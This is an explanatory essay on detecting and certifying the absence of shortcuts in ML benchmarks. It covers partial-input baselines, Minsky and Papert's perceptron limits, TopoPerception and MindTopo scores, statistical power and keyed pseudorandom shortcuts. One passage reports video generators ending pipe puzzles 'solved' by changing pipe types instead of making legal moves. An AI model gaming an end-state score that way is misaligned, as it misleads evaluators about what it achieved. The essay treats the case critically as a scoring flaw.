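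In *DatBench* (2026), all the models tested failed the same 693 of the 1,948 items in ChartQAPro, a set of questions about charts. A judging model classified 335 of those 693 as ambiguous, wrongly labelled or too low in resolution. If it was right, a benchmark made up of only the unsolved items would be nearly half defective.

Filters remain common. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026), for example, applies two to benchmarks that combine images with text. The first deletes items on which every model gets full marks. This saves computing time and can't change how those models rank on a benchmark, since they all lose the same number of correct answers, but it isn't aimed at shortcuts. The second deletes items on which models that aren't shown the image average at least two thirds of full marks. This one is better suited to removing shortcuts because it uses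 a partial-input baseline. Together, the filters removed 30.0% of 386,324 items from 43 benchmarks.

### Should every simple correlation go?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a strict standard for what a clean language dataset would look like. They argue that in a test of language understanding, no single feature, such as the presence of one word, should say anything about the label. With two labels, this means

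p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5

for every label y and every feature xᵢ. Their example is the word "amazing", which appears more often in positive film reviews than in negative ones. For a program that sorts reviews, this is useful information. For a test of whether a model understands language, they consider it a shortcut, because a competent reader also understands "not amazing" and sarcasm.

They also explain why real datasets will rarely meet this standard. Suppose that "amazing" is perfectly balanced in an ideal collection, but the person choosing reviews rejects a negative one containing it with probability r. The share of reviews with "amazing" that are positive becomes

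1 / (2 − r).

If r is 0.1, the share is 52.6%, and collecting more reviews in the same way won't bring it back to 50%. It will only make the imbalance easier to detect. To find such words, Gardner and colleagues calculate

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where n is the number of times a word appears, p̂ is the share of those appearances with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without any correlation. In SNLI, p₀ is one third. A word with one label 40% of the time has a z of 4.2 if it appears 900 times and 6.0 if it appears 1,800 times. After correcting for the 28,000 words tested, the threshold is about 5, so only the second would count as a shortcut.

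Many SNLI words exceed the threshold, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "near". With enough data, even a trivial correlation would exceed it, so Gardner and colleagues checked whether a model trained on SNLI responded to these words. Given single words as input, the model assigned each label an average probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly linked to that label than for the 50 least linked. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

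Filtering brings a dataset closer to this standard. Gardner and colleagues examined SNLI items that another filtering method had selected as ambiguous, and found far fewer suspicious words than in a random sample of the same size. But they have reservations about deleting whole items because of one word. A filter could, for example, remove almost every SNLI sentence containing the telltale word "nobody".

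Schwartz and Stanovsky reply that balancing single words still leaves shortcuts, while balancing every combination of words would also remove what a model should learn. In their example, the training phrases "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the data meet Gardner and colleagues' standard. A model can still memorise the pairs, and will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". To prevent this, a designer would have to balance the pairs too, by making "very good" negative as often as positive, which would leave nothing to learn from the phrases.

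Their other objection is that some correlations are worth learning. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader should assume so unless the text suggests otherwise. A dataset with equal numbers of happy and unhappy recipients would not teach a model this. The objection is weaker for test data, since a language model has already learned about gifts from pretraining and a balanced test won't change that. Schwartz and Stanovsky also accept that partial balancing can help models generalise.

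The argument about pairs matters more for benchmarks. Some combination of features has to predict the label, or the questions would have no right answers, and a filter that can use that combination may delete the items where it is clearest. A designer can reduce this risk by filtering with restricted models. A colour-only model would have given the green maple leaf with the clear outline a low score, so the leaf would have stayed in the dataset. The designer should retrain the restricted models after every round and stop when their accuracy falls to chance. Removing more items after that would create the opposite shortcut, with red leaves now indicating oak.

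## Can a dataset be built so that shortcuts cannot exist?

A designer can try to choose a label that no shortcut could predict, instead of removing shortcuts from an existing dataset. Topology, the mathematical study of what stays the same when a shape bends or stretches, seems a good source of such labels. For example, whether a drawing consists of one piece or two doesn't depend on its colour, texture or size, and a gap one pixel wide can change the answer. Zhou and colleagues used this idea to build their TopoPerception benchmark, which they describe as "shortcut-free".

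A mathematical result from the 1960s gives the idea some support, but it has an important exception and covers only one kind of model.

### What a sum of local evidence cannot detect

Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, studied perceptrons, an early type of pattern-recognition machine. Their version runs many small tests on a black-and-white picture, gives each test a fixed weight, and adds up the results. If X is the picture, φ a test with the result 0 or 1, α_φ its weight and θ a threshold, the machine answers yes when

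Σ α_φ φ(X) > θ.

The order of a property is the smallest k for which such a machine can recognise the property in every picture using tests that each depend on at most k pixels. The pixels in one test may lie far apart.

Some properties that look global have a low order. A figure is convex if the midpoint between any two of its points also belongs to it. Each test can look at just those three points, so convexity has an order of at most 3. But Minsky and Papert proved that no fixed k is enough to test connectedness, meaning that the whole figure is in one piece, as pictures get larger. They later found that k must grow at least roughly with the square root of the number of pixels.

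The argument is easiest to follow when each test is limited to one small patch. Suppose a figure has three long horizontal bars, one above the other. At the left end, a short clip joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar, and a second clip does the same at the right end. All three bars are connected if one clip goes up and the other goes down, but if both go the same way, one bar is separate from the other two.

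If the bars are longer than a patch, no test can see both clips. Each clip then adds its own amount to the total S, whatever the other clip does, so

S(up, up) + S(down, down) = S(up, down) + S(down, up).

The two connected pictures on the right must both score above the threshold, and the two disconnected ones on the left must not. The two sums would then be unequal, so no choice of weights works.

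Brendel and Bethge's BagNets, which classify photographs from small patches, are closely related to this machine because they average the scores of separate patches. The proof therefore gives an auditor a useful restricted model, one that provably cannot compute the intended feature on all images.

A model that sums patches can still score above chance. If the four pictures are equally common, it can get three of them right, or 75%, by answering "disconnected" only when both clips go up. As with the stars and moons, it has 0 bits of usable information despite this accuracy, so an auditor who uses a BagNet here should measure both accuracy and usable information.

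The theorem also covers only machines that add up their evidence once. Minsky and Papert suspected that some of their results would fail if the definitions changed slightly. They also noted that a machine with two layers can in principle recognise any class of figures, though it may need an impractical number of parts. Modern networks have many layers, so the theorem does not rule out that they could learn connectedness or combine local clues in ways that a single sum cannot.

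### The exception

The Euler number, which is the number of separate pieces in a picture minus the number of holes, is a topological quantity that can be computed from small patches. *Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023) sets out the theorem from Minsky and Papert's later book *Perceptrons* that if a property depends only on topology and its order stays bounded as pictures grow, it must be a function of the Euler number. But not every function of the Euler number has bounded order. For a picture of scattered single pixels, the Euler number is the number of pixels, and deciding whether that is odd requires a test that looks at all the places where a pixel could be.

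To compute the Euler number, slide a window of 2 × 2 pixels across the picture and count three kinds of pattern. Let Q₁ be the number of windows with exactly one filled pixel, Q₃ the number with exactly three, and Q_D the number with two filled pixels on a diagonal. If shapes that touch only at a corner count as separate, the formula, which Landini, in *Euler number*, uses in a short image-analysis program, is

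E = (Q₁ − Q₃ + 2Q_D) / 4.

Each window with one filled pixel marks an outward corner, and each window with three marks an inward corner. A solid square has four outward corners, so E is 1. The hole in a hollow square adds four inward corners, which lowers E to 0. In the table, squares of 3 × 3 pixels represent discs and rings. None of the pictures contains a diagonal pattern.

| Picture | Windows with one filled pixel | Windows with three | Euler number |
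|---|---|---|---|
| One disc | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Two discs | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| A disc and a ring | 8 | 4 | 1 |

A program that processes at most four pixels at a time could score 100% on a benchmark for telling one disc from two, even though the task appears to test global perception. The program could use local pixel counts to compute the Euler number, which is the number of connected pieces minus the number of holes. This is 1 for one disc and 2 for two discs. The Euler number doesn't separate one disc from a disc and a ring, since it is 1 in both cases.

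A local model can still tell these pictures apart easily, because the second has twice as many outward corners and nearly twice as many filled pixels. *Local Properties of Binary Images in Two Dimensions* (Gray, 1971) showed that area and perimeter are "locally countable", like the Euler number. *Area, Perimeter & Euler Number in Continuous Gray-level Images* (Horn, 2001) describes these as the three properties of a black-and-white image that local computations can add up. A designer therefore has to match all three between the classes, as in the following two pictures.

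```
. . # . .        # # # . .
. . # . .        # . # . .
# # # # #        # # # . .
. . # . .        . . . . .
. . # . .        . . . . #
```

The cross on the left is one piece without a hole. The picture on the right has two pieces, one of which has a hole. Both pictures have 9 filled pixels, a perimeter of 20 and an Euler number of 1. Each contains eight 2 × 2 windows with one filled pixel, eight with two and four with three, so any model that adds up evidence from windows of this size gives both pictures the same total. A model with 3 × 3 windows could still detect the isolated dot, so the figures have to be larger for models that use larger windows.

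The limits of the local formula also matter in practice. *Emulating Non-Differentiable Metrics via Knowledge-Guided Learning* (2026), a study of rainfall maps, compared a local calculation with a neural network trained to count connected areas of rain. The local calculation could return only the number of areas minus the number of holes. Because rain fields contain many holes, it predicted the number of areas badly, and the network did much better.

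### How TopoPerception makes its images

Each TopoPerception image starts from a grid of n × n nodes. A program joins them with a random spanning tree, a set of connections that links all the nodes without forming a loop. Each node becomes a block of 3 × 3 pixels, and the image is 4n + 1 pixels wide. The easiest level has 7 × 7 nodes, which gives an image of 29 × 29 pixels, about the size of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. Higher levels use finer grids. The number of possible trees grows roughly as e^(1.166n²), so memorising images would not help a model.

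The images come from a dataset that the group released with its work on shortcut hull learning. Zhou and colleagues also credit that work for the difficulty levels and for dividing shortcuts into two types, a division they call a "Morgan's Canon of data". In the first type, a model can find the answer from the text alone. In the second, it needs the image but can use the wrong part of it, such as a local feature.

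TopoPerception certainly excludes the first type. Its question and five answer options are the same for every image, so the text has no connection with the correct answer for any model to learn. This is a stronger guarantee than a low score from a text-only model.

The argument about the second type is weaker. Zhou and colleagues reason that an image labelled by topology can contain no local shortcut because topological properties are independent of local features. The mathematics guarantees independence only in the sense that someone can always redraw a figure with different local features and keep its topology. A dataset without shortcuts needs statistical independence, meaning that local features don't predict the label among the images the generator produces.

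A spanning tree shows how the two can differ. A tree on 49 nodes always has 48 connections. Suppose a designer made new classes by adding or removing connections. The examples below are invented and aren't TopoPerception's classes.

| Change to the tree | Pieces | Holes | Euler number | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 48 |
| Remove one connection | 2 | 0 | 2 | 47 |
| Add one connection | 1 | 1 | 0 | 49 |
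| Remove one, then close a loop in one of the pieces | 2 | 1 | 1 | 48 |

The first three classes have different Euler numbers, so counting 2 × 2 windows would separate them perfectly. They also have different numbers of connections and therefore of filled pixels, so counting filled pixels is an even simpler shortcut. The first and last classes have the same Euler number and the same number of connections. In such drawings the Euler number is the number of nodes minus the number of connections, so a designer can keep it constant by keeping the number of connections fixed.

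Zhou and colleagues show pictures of their three classes but don't report whether the classes have equal Euler numbers. Counting windows in the 300 images of one level would show this almost instantly. If the numbers differ, the benchmark contains a local shortcut even though its labels are topological.

### Shapes and mazes

Zhou and colleagues chose topology partly because of shortcuts in two older kinds of test. In the first, a model has to recognise an object's shape. It can tell a circle from a square by how sharply a small piece of the outline bends, without using the whole figure. This example is convincing, and Minsky and Papert had found a similar shortcut. Their patch-based machine could recognise triangles by counting corners and rejecting any picture with a loose line end.

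The second kind of test shows a maze and asks whether two points are connected. If they are, a model needs to find only one route, but proving that they aren't may require exploring every route. Zhou and colleagues call this a local shortcut, but it seems more accurate to call it a difference in difficulty between the two answers, since the one route may wind through the entire maze. A point with walls on all four sides would be a clearer local shortcut, because a model could answer by looking only at a small patch around it.

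Whether following a route counts as a shortcut depends on what the test is meant to measure. Minsky and Papert described a procedure that decides whether a figure is connected by moving along its edges step by step, remembering only two positions at a time. Every step is local, but the answer is always right. A language model that wrote and ran such a program on a TopoPerception image could score 100% without perceiving the image's global structure. The program would be a legitimate method if the test were only meant to measure whether a model can answer questions about connectedness, but TopoPerception claims to test global visual perception, so there it would be a shortcut.

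### Is 12% to 33% the same as chance?

Zhou and colleagues tested seven models that were among the strongest in 2025, without training them on the task. The test set for each level contained 100 images per class. Options B, C and D stood for the three classes, and A and E were never correct.

They write that most of the scores on the easiest level were statistically indistinguishable from 20%, the score expected from guessing among five options. With 300 images, the standard error around 20% is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 300), or 2.3 percentage points. But four of the seven scores are more than three standard errors from 20%.

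| Model | Accuracy | Standard errors from 20% | Share of B, C and D answers if the model ignores the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | +0.9 | 66% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | −0.1 | 59% |
| o3 | 12.0% | −3.5 | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.0% | +4.3 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24.3% | +1.9 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% | +5.8 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.7% | +4.6 | 92% |

The scores still fit the idea that the models ignored the images, because 20% is the right baseline only for a model that chooses all five letters equally often. A model that ignores the image is right a third of the time when it picks B, C or D, and never when it picks A or E. Its expected accuracy is therefore

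(share of answers that are B, C or D) / 3,

which can lie anywhere between 0 and 33.3%. The last column of the table works backwards from each score, with a margin of error of several points. It agrees with the preferences that Zhou and colleagues report. For example, o3 strongly favoured A, which is never correct, and both Gemini models favoured C.

The better evidence is that each model distributed its answers in nearly the same way for all three classes of image. A model that could see the difference even slightly should have distributed its answers differently between classes. Zhou and colleagues show these distributions in charts without a formal test. One result fits this pattern less well. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a valid option, its precision averaged 48.4% over the three classes, while a model that ignored the image should average about 33.3%. Since it favoured C so strongly,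 its precision on the other two classes rests on relatively few answers, and chance could explain the difference.

Zhou and colleagues observe that within each company's models, those with stronger reasoning scored lower, and suggest that reasoning in words may interfere with perception. This conclusion also fails if the models ignored the images, because their accuracy would then measure only how often they avoided A and E. The two Gemini models' scores differ by only eight images out of 300.

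### Failure by every model is weak evidence

The low scores would show that TopoPerception has no shortcuts only if the models had been able to find a shortcut and learn which answer it indicated. Suppose someone had added a grey pixel to the top left corner of every image in the first class. The seven models would probably have scored just as badly, because nothing in the question connects a grey pixel with option B. A small network trained on a few hundred of the images would have learned the connection quickly.

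Zhou and colleagues similarly distinguish statistical shortcuts, which a model learns from regularities across many items, from semantic ones, which are apparent from a single item. They argue that semantic shortcuts are the main risk when a benchmark tests models that haven't been trained on it. That is reasonable for how they used TopoPerception, but it means their experiment could not have detected a statistical shortcut. The regularities in VSI-Bench, for example, showed up mainly when a text-only model was trained on its questions.

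A more convincing experiment would train restricted models on TopoPerception's images. The generator can produce as many as needed, so too little data would not explain a failure. One model could receive only the number of filled pixels, another the counts of 2 × 2 patterns, and a third could be a BagNet with patches much smaller than the image. If all of them stayed at chance while a flexible network learned the task, that would be good evidence against the shortcuts those models could use, though not against every possible shortcut.

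### Newer models and newer topological tests

By 2026, some models could solve at least some topological tasks. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on computer-generated scenes. In four of the tasks, models must say which points in a maze are connected, count the holes in a board, answer questions about sheep inside nested fences, and decide whether a rope is really knotted.

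| Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6-Sol | Best of the other 11 models | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 70.7% | 33.0% | 10.7% | 4.3% |
| Holes | 33.3% | 26.3% | 27.3% | 6.7% |
| Sheep and fences | 35.3% | 31.3% | 42.3% | 5.5% |
| Knots | 62.0% | 25.3% | 41.7% | 14.0% |

These results don't show how the same models would do on TopoPerception, which uses different images. But auditors who left out the two strongest models would have seen almost only scores near chance on the maze task, and might have concluded that no model could do it. GPT-6 Astra did as well as people on the easier half of the mazes. Difficulty settings matter just as much. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 33.0% on the mazes in the table and 88.7% on a larger set from the benchmark's earlier version, where people scored 98.3%.

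Ge and colleagues also classified 910 wrong answers and failed attempts by two of the weaker models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and InternVL3.5, to see why they failed. On questions about a fixed scene, 47.5% of the failures came from misreading the image. Microsoft's *MindTopo reveals VLMs' spatial reasoning abilities* gives missed walls, openings and crossings as examples. Another 33.8% came from not following instructions, and for InternVL3.5 most of these were answers that stopped before reaching a conclusion. Misunderstandings of topology itself accounted for less than 2% of each model's failures.

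*TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in grid puzzles about connectivity, closed loops and symmetry. The leading models tested solved fewer than a quarter of the hard puzzles, and they struggled mainly with extracting the rules' consequences from the layout, not with reasoning about them afterwards. A model that can't read the layout properly will fail whether or not the dataset contains a shortcut.

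MindTopo also contains simpler regularities, even though its labels are topological. One of its tasks shows two strings of coloured beads and asks whether their colours are in the same order, reversed, rotated or different. At the easy level, the correct answer is "identical" for 12 of the 13 questions of this type, so a model that always gave that answer would score 92%. The hard level has 18 questions for each of the four answers. Its two strings always contain the same colours in the same numbers, with the same colours at the ends, so a model can't rely on colour counts or end colours.

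The task with holes is close to the Euler-number exception. The board is a single piece, so its number of holes is 1 minus its Euler number, and a model can count openings one at a time without relating them to one another. The designers made individual openings harder to recognise by adding pits that don't go all the way through and holes with a partial floor, but a model can still recognise each opening mostly from local information. A high score would show that a model can count holes, which is fair to test, but it would be weak evidence of global perception.

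Training a model on a dataset can reveal further regularities in it. Ge and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-VL-2B on several of the tasks at the easy level. Its score rose from 11.2% to 79.6% on knots and from 9.4% to 58.2% on sheep, but hardly improved on mazes. They attribute the gains to visual patterns that recur across scenes, such as the crossings of a closed curve. The task may require using some of these patterns, since a knot can't be identified without looking at its crossings. But a version of the model trained on four other tasks scored only 15.5% on knots, so most of what the model learned from the knot images was specific to them. Ge and colleagues also compare the full task with text-only and appearance-only versions, which is the right kind of control for distinguishing shortcuts from patterns the task requires.

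The scoring rule can create a shortcut even when the images don't. In another part of the study, video generators had to show a puzzle being solved, for example by rotating pieces of pipe until they all connected to a source. One generator, LTX-2.5, ended 35.2% of its pipe videos with a solved puzzle. Ge and colleagues checked the earlier frames and found that none of these videos had followed the rules, and that the types of pipe had changed in 99% of them. Across three puzzles and six generators, none of the 1,890 videos reached a solution through legal moves alone. Scoring only the final picture would have counted many of them as successes.

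## When no model finds a shortcut, what has been shown?

If every restricted model in a set scores at chance on a new benchmark, this shows that these models, with this training and this many test items, found nothing that predicts the labels. The benchmark may still contain a shortcut. It might be spread over parts of the item that no restricted model receives together, the models might have failed to learn it, or its effect might be too small for the test to detect. There are also shortcuts that no practical model could find.

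### Clues split between two halves

In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng and colleagues built datasets that partial-input models cannot solve even though the answer is obvious from the full input. They started from SNLI, which has three labels (true, false and undecided). In the simplest version, they made three copies of each example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model then sees three identical inputs with different labels, so it can't beat chance. A model that also sees the premise can read the label from it.

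An auditor could catch this by also running a premise-only model, but neither model would catch a second version. In that version, Feng and colleagues added one of three code words to the premise (A, C or E) and one of three others to the hypothesis (B, D or F). Each pair of code words indicates one label.

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | True | Undecided | False |
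| C in the premise | False | True | Undecided |
| E in the premise | Undecided | False | True |

Every code word appears once with each label, so neither half alone helps predict the label. If the data contain only these nine pairs, both partial-input models stay at chance, while a model given both halves can score 100%. A linear model that adds separate evidence from the two words also gains no usable information, as with the stars and moons.

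The same trick works in a benchmark with more parts, such as images, questions and answer options. The label could depend on three code words, one in each part, chosen so that any two of them reveal nothing about the label. Every partial-input baseline would fail. Only a model that sees the whole item could use the clue, and its success would look exactly like the ability the designers hoped to find. A better restricted model would see a little of every part, such as the length of each option, the first word of the question and the average brightness of the image.

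Feng and colleagues tried something similar on the real SNLI. Their BERT model scored 88.28% with the full input and 70.10% with only the hypothesis. Adding the premise's last noun to the hypothesis raised the score to 74.6%. The extra 4.5 points amount to 15% of the "hard" items, the ones the hypothesis-only model had got wrong.

One of these hypotheses was that a young boy is crying, and the added noun was "camera". The hypothesis-only model answered "true", but with the extra word the model correctly answered "false", probably because children in the training data often smile at cameras. The added noun can sometimes help a person a little, although Feng and colleagues consider it useless. In another example, the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys. Some of the 4.5 points may therefore reflect a reasonable guess about the premise. But the model's input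 did not include what either boy was doing, and the usual hypothesis-only and premise-only baselines could not have found this clue.

### Models that fail to learn

A model can also score at chance because its training didn't work. Path-X, a task in the Long Range Arena benchmark, is an example. Each image contains two white points, and a model has to decide whether a dashed line connects them. The model receives the 128 × 128 pixels as a sequence of 16,384 values. In the benchmark's original experiments, a standard transformer and seven variants all scored at chance.

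Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, repeated the experiment with transformers of comparable size, but first trained them either to fill in hidden pixels or to predict the next one. This extra training used only the task's own training images, without labels. After ordinary training on the labels, the models scored 87.7% and 88.1%. An auditor relying on the original eight transformers could have wrongly concluded that nothing in the images predicted the labels, and the agreement between eight architectures would have made this mistake more convincing.

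Transformers can also perform well without the extra stage. Amos and colleagues trained a larger transformer from scratch using rotary embeddings, a way of representing the distance between positions in the sequence, and it reached 84.7% on Path-X. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, also got good results on the benchmark by combining rotary embeddings with methods that make better use of limited data.

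Miralles-González and colleagues also trained convolutional networks whose layers each covered only a short stretch of the sequence. On Pathfinder, a smaller version of Path-X, networks with windows of 5, 7, 11, 21 and 31 pixels all scored between 51% and 52%, but a network with a window of 61 pixels scored 72.3%. The five failures were therefore poor evidence of how the sixth network would do. The narrow windows were more informative when they succeeded. On a task that involves judging whether film reviews are positive, a network with a window of five characters scored 89.0%, compared with 90.4% for one of the best models. Its four layers could connect characters at most eight places apart, so the task requires almost no long-range connections, even though it is part of a benchmark meant to test them.

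An auditor can check for failed training by planting a shortcut, such as a small mark that gives away the label of 10% of the items. If a model doesn't learn to use the mark, its chance-level score on the original data is weak evidence that the data has no shortcut. If it does, then it can learn clues about as easy as the mark, but it could still miss harder ones. For example, the transformers that failed on Path-X might well have learned to use a white square in the corner of the image.

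Detection software needs the same kind of check. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) present a package of 20 methods that look for traces of attributes such as sex or race in a model's internal representations. They tested 12 of them on artificial data in which they controlled how much two groups differed. Three methods raised an alarm every time, even when the groups did not differ, and four never raised one, however large the difference. Requiring seven of the 12 to agree eliminated false alarms. But the three constant alarms count towards the seven, so the rule requires agreement from four of the five methods whose results varied. For a small difference (an effect size of 0.2), only five of the 12 raised an alarm, so the rule would have missed it.

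### How small a shortcut can 1,000 items reveal?

Even a well-trained model can only reveal shortcuts that affect enough items. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 test items with two equally common labels, and a restricted model gets exactly 500 right. Its accuracy over an endless supply of similar items might be a little higher than 50%. If p̂ is the observed accuracy and n the number of items, the one-sided 95% upper limit is approximately

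p̂ + 1.645 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) = 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.0158 = 0.526.

Suppose a shortcut gives the correct answer to 3% of the items and the model guesses on the rest. Its expected accuracy is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.5 = 0.515, or 51.5%, which is below the 52.6% limit. An auditor who reports a shortcut only when accuracy exceeds that limit will miss this one about three times out of four.

In general, if the upper limit is u, a shortcut that the model uses could determine the answers to as large a fraction as 2u − 1 of the items. The table assumes that the model gets exactly half of the items right.

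| Test items | Upper limit on accuracy | Largest share of items the shortcut could settle |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58.2% | 16.4% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 5.2% |
| 3,000 | 51.5% | 3.0% |
| 10,000 | 50.8% | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 50.3% | 0.5% |

Halving the values in the last column takes four times as many items, and no finite number of items brings them to zero. Using more models makes the limits higher if they all have to hold at once. With ten models, a simple correction gives each model a 99.5% confidence limit instead of a 95% one. For 1,000 items, that raises the limit to 54.1%, so a shortcut could settle up to 8.1% of the items.

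Whether such a small shortcut matters depends on the models under test. Suppose the shortcut settles 3% of the items. A model that would get 90% of the items right anyway can gain only about 0.3 points from it, provided the shortcut items are no harder for that model than the others. A model that is mostly guessing gains 1.5 points, which could be enough to change a ranking.

These limits apply to one trained model, not to the method that produced it. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) shows how different evaluating a model is from evaluating a method. Suppose a training method finds a shortcut with one training set in ten, scoring 100% when it does and 50% otherwise. Its average accuracy is 55%. An auditor who trains one model will see 50% nine times out of ten, and testing that model on a million new items will only confirm the 50%.

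Luo and Barber prove that running a training method and observing the results can't give a useful general bound on its average performance unless the available data are many times larger than one training set. This limit holds even if we assume that small changes to the training data have little effect, unless the method produces nearly the same model every time. The leaf researchers' cross-validation doesn't solve this problem, because its five models learn from heavily overlapping sets of 800 photographs. An auditor can therefore bound the accuracy of a particular convolutional network, but not what convolutional networks in general would learn from 800 such photographs.

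### When a clue overlaps with the intended feature

Some questions about shortcuts are hard to answer even with plenty of data. Patients with severe COVID-19 have more opacity in their lungs, and they may also be more likely to go to certain hospitals. A hospital's watermark on the X-ray could then predict the disease only because it reflects how ill the patients are. An auditor would want to know whether the watermark still predicts the diagnosis among patients with the same opacity.

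Statisticians call this a test of conditional independence. Let X be the watermark, Y the diagnosis and Z the opacity. The watermark adds nothing if

p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) p(y | z)

for every value of the three variables. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no test can settle this question in general when Z is continuous. Suppose a test gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time in every situation where the watermark adds nothing. Then it also raises the alarm at most 5% of the time when the watermark does add something. This is true for any number of patients and any strength of the connection, so the test is no better than an alarm that goes off at random.

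The proof hides X in the far digits of Z. If a patient's opacity is 0.734 and the hospital's watermark is number 2, the opacity becomes 0.734000...0002, with as many zeros as necessary. The data look almost the same, but the exact opacity now reveals the watermark, so the watermark adds no information beyond the opacity. A test that raised the alarm for the original data would also raise it for the altered data, where the alarm is false. A test could look for X in one particular place, so the full proof considers many hiding places and shows that at least one of them works.

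The result depends on Z being continuous. If doctors recorded opacity only as mild, moderate or severe, an auditor could run a separate test within each group. The problem also disappears if the auditor knows how X is distributed for each value of Z. That is unrealistic for hospital records but possible for computer-generated images, where the designer writes the rule that chooses the background.

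Otherwise, the auditor has to assume that the relationships are reasonably smooth. Shah and Peters propose a test that predicts X from Z and Y from Z, then checks whether the prediction errors are related. For patient i, it calculates

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − f̂(zᵢ))(yᵢ − ĝ(zᵢ)),

where f̂ and ĝ are the two prediction rules. An average of R far from zero suggests that the watermark adds information. The test is reliable if the predictions are accurate enough, but it can miss connections that cancel out. For instance, a watermark might make the diagnosis more likely at low opacity and less likely at high opacity.

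He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* that hidden digits don't explain why such tests often fail on real data. They attribute many false alarms to inaccurate predictions. If both prediction rules miss the same effect of opacity, both errors contain it, and the watermark and the diagnosis seem to have a connection that opacity doesn't explain. The researchers also found that making a test more sensitive can produce more false alarms.

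The impossibility result doesn't affect partial-input baselines. They test whether part of the input predicts the label at all, which an auditor can check reliably by shuffling the labels and comparing the scores. For many benchmarks, even a perfect test of conditional independence would miss an obvious shortcut. In the photographs of cows and camels, the grass is such a shortcut, but it adds no information about the label once the animal's body is known, because the body determines the label completely.

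### A shortcut that requires a secret key

Models can also miss a shortcut because finding it would take too much computation. A pseudorandom function, for example, combines a secret key with an input to produce bits that no program can distinguish from coin flips in a reasonable time without the key. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of cryptography assumes they do.

A designer could use one to build a dataset of cows and camels:

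1. Choose a secret key k.
2. Choose a different random serial number r for each photograph.
3. Calculate the bit F(k, r), where F is the pseudorandom function. Photograph a cow if the bit is 1 and a camel if it is 0.
4. Hide r in tiny changes to the brightness of the pixels.

Every label is correct, and a model can solve the task by recognising the animal. But anyone with the key can also read r and calculate the label without looking at the animal, so the dataset contains a perfect shortcut.

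Suppose a model without the key could learn from the serial numbers and reach 60% accuracy on new ones. If the labels came from real coin flips, the same model would score 50%, because coin flips are independent. Training the model and checking its score would distinguish the function from coin flips, which contradicts the assumption. So every practical model without the key must score very close to 50%, whatever its architecture, and adding more such models doesn't help. Trying all the keys would work in principle, but a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

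Formally, the serial numbers may provide a full bit of usable information to a large network, because some setting of its parameters computes F with the right key. Training would not find that setting in practice, so an estimate based on trained models would be close to zero.

This argument shows that running practical models can't provide a general proof that a dataset contains no shortcut. It is less worrying for ordinary benchmarks, because nobody creates such a code by accident and a shortcut that no available model can learn doesn't raise any model's score. However, a benchmark's designer could use the key to train a model that does suspiciously well. Subliminal learning is a milder case, since its signals affect some models strongly and others hardly at all.

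### What a designer can certify

A designer can still certify that particular models don't beat chance by more than a certain amount. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) come close to doing this for the second version of TruthfulQA, which pairs one true answer with one false one. They trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, mostly about negation, hedging and length. Without access to the question, the classifier was right 68.9% of the time, with an AUC of 0.715.

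They then set a target AUC and repeatedly removed the pair of answers that most reinforced the surface differences, retraining the classifier each time. Once the AUC reached the target, they put back any pairs that didn't raise it above the target. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, with an AUC of 0.528 (guessing gives 0.5).

The result is useful because it names the features and gives a number, but it covers only those features. The same six gave an AUC of 0.591 on SNLI, where better hypothesis-only models are right about 70% of the time. Their AUC of 0.509 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, therefore does not prove that PIQA is free of shortcuts. On the full TruthfulQA, the language model that Chandak and colleagues trained on the options alone scored 83%, well above the six-feature classifier. Some of that difference may come from knowledge, because a language model can recognise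 some answers as true without the question. Namjoo and colleagues also chose the 476 pairs using the same features they report, so new pairs from the same writers would probably contain the original clues.

For the leaves, a certificate could be more complete. Suppose the researchers train the colour-only model and the patch model on the 600 green leaves, then photograph 3,000 new green leaves, half of them oaks. The colour-only model gets 1,497 right (49.9%) and the patch model 1,521 (50.7%). These results are invented, like the certificate:

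On green leaves collected in the same way as these 3,000, this colour-only model is at most 51.7% accurate and this patch model at most 52.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both limits hold together with 95% confidence. The researchers trained each model once on 600 leaves, using the published code and settings, and did not change it after collecting the test leaves. In a separate check, they planted a mark that gave away 10% of the labels, and models trained the same way learned to use it. They tried no other restricted models. The result does not cover a leaf's position in the frame, clues that combine colour with pattern, pretrained models, or leaves from other sources.

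The sentence about other models prevents selective reporting. Without it, an auditor could try 20 restricted models, report only the two that failed to find a shortcut, and produce an accurate certificate for a dataset full of shortcuts. Publishing the list of models and the acceptable limits before the test would make this harder.

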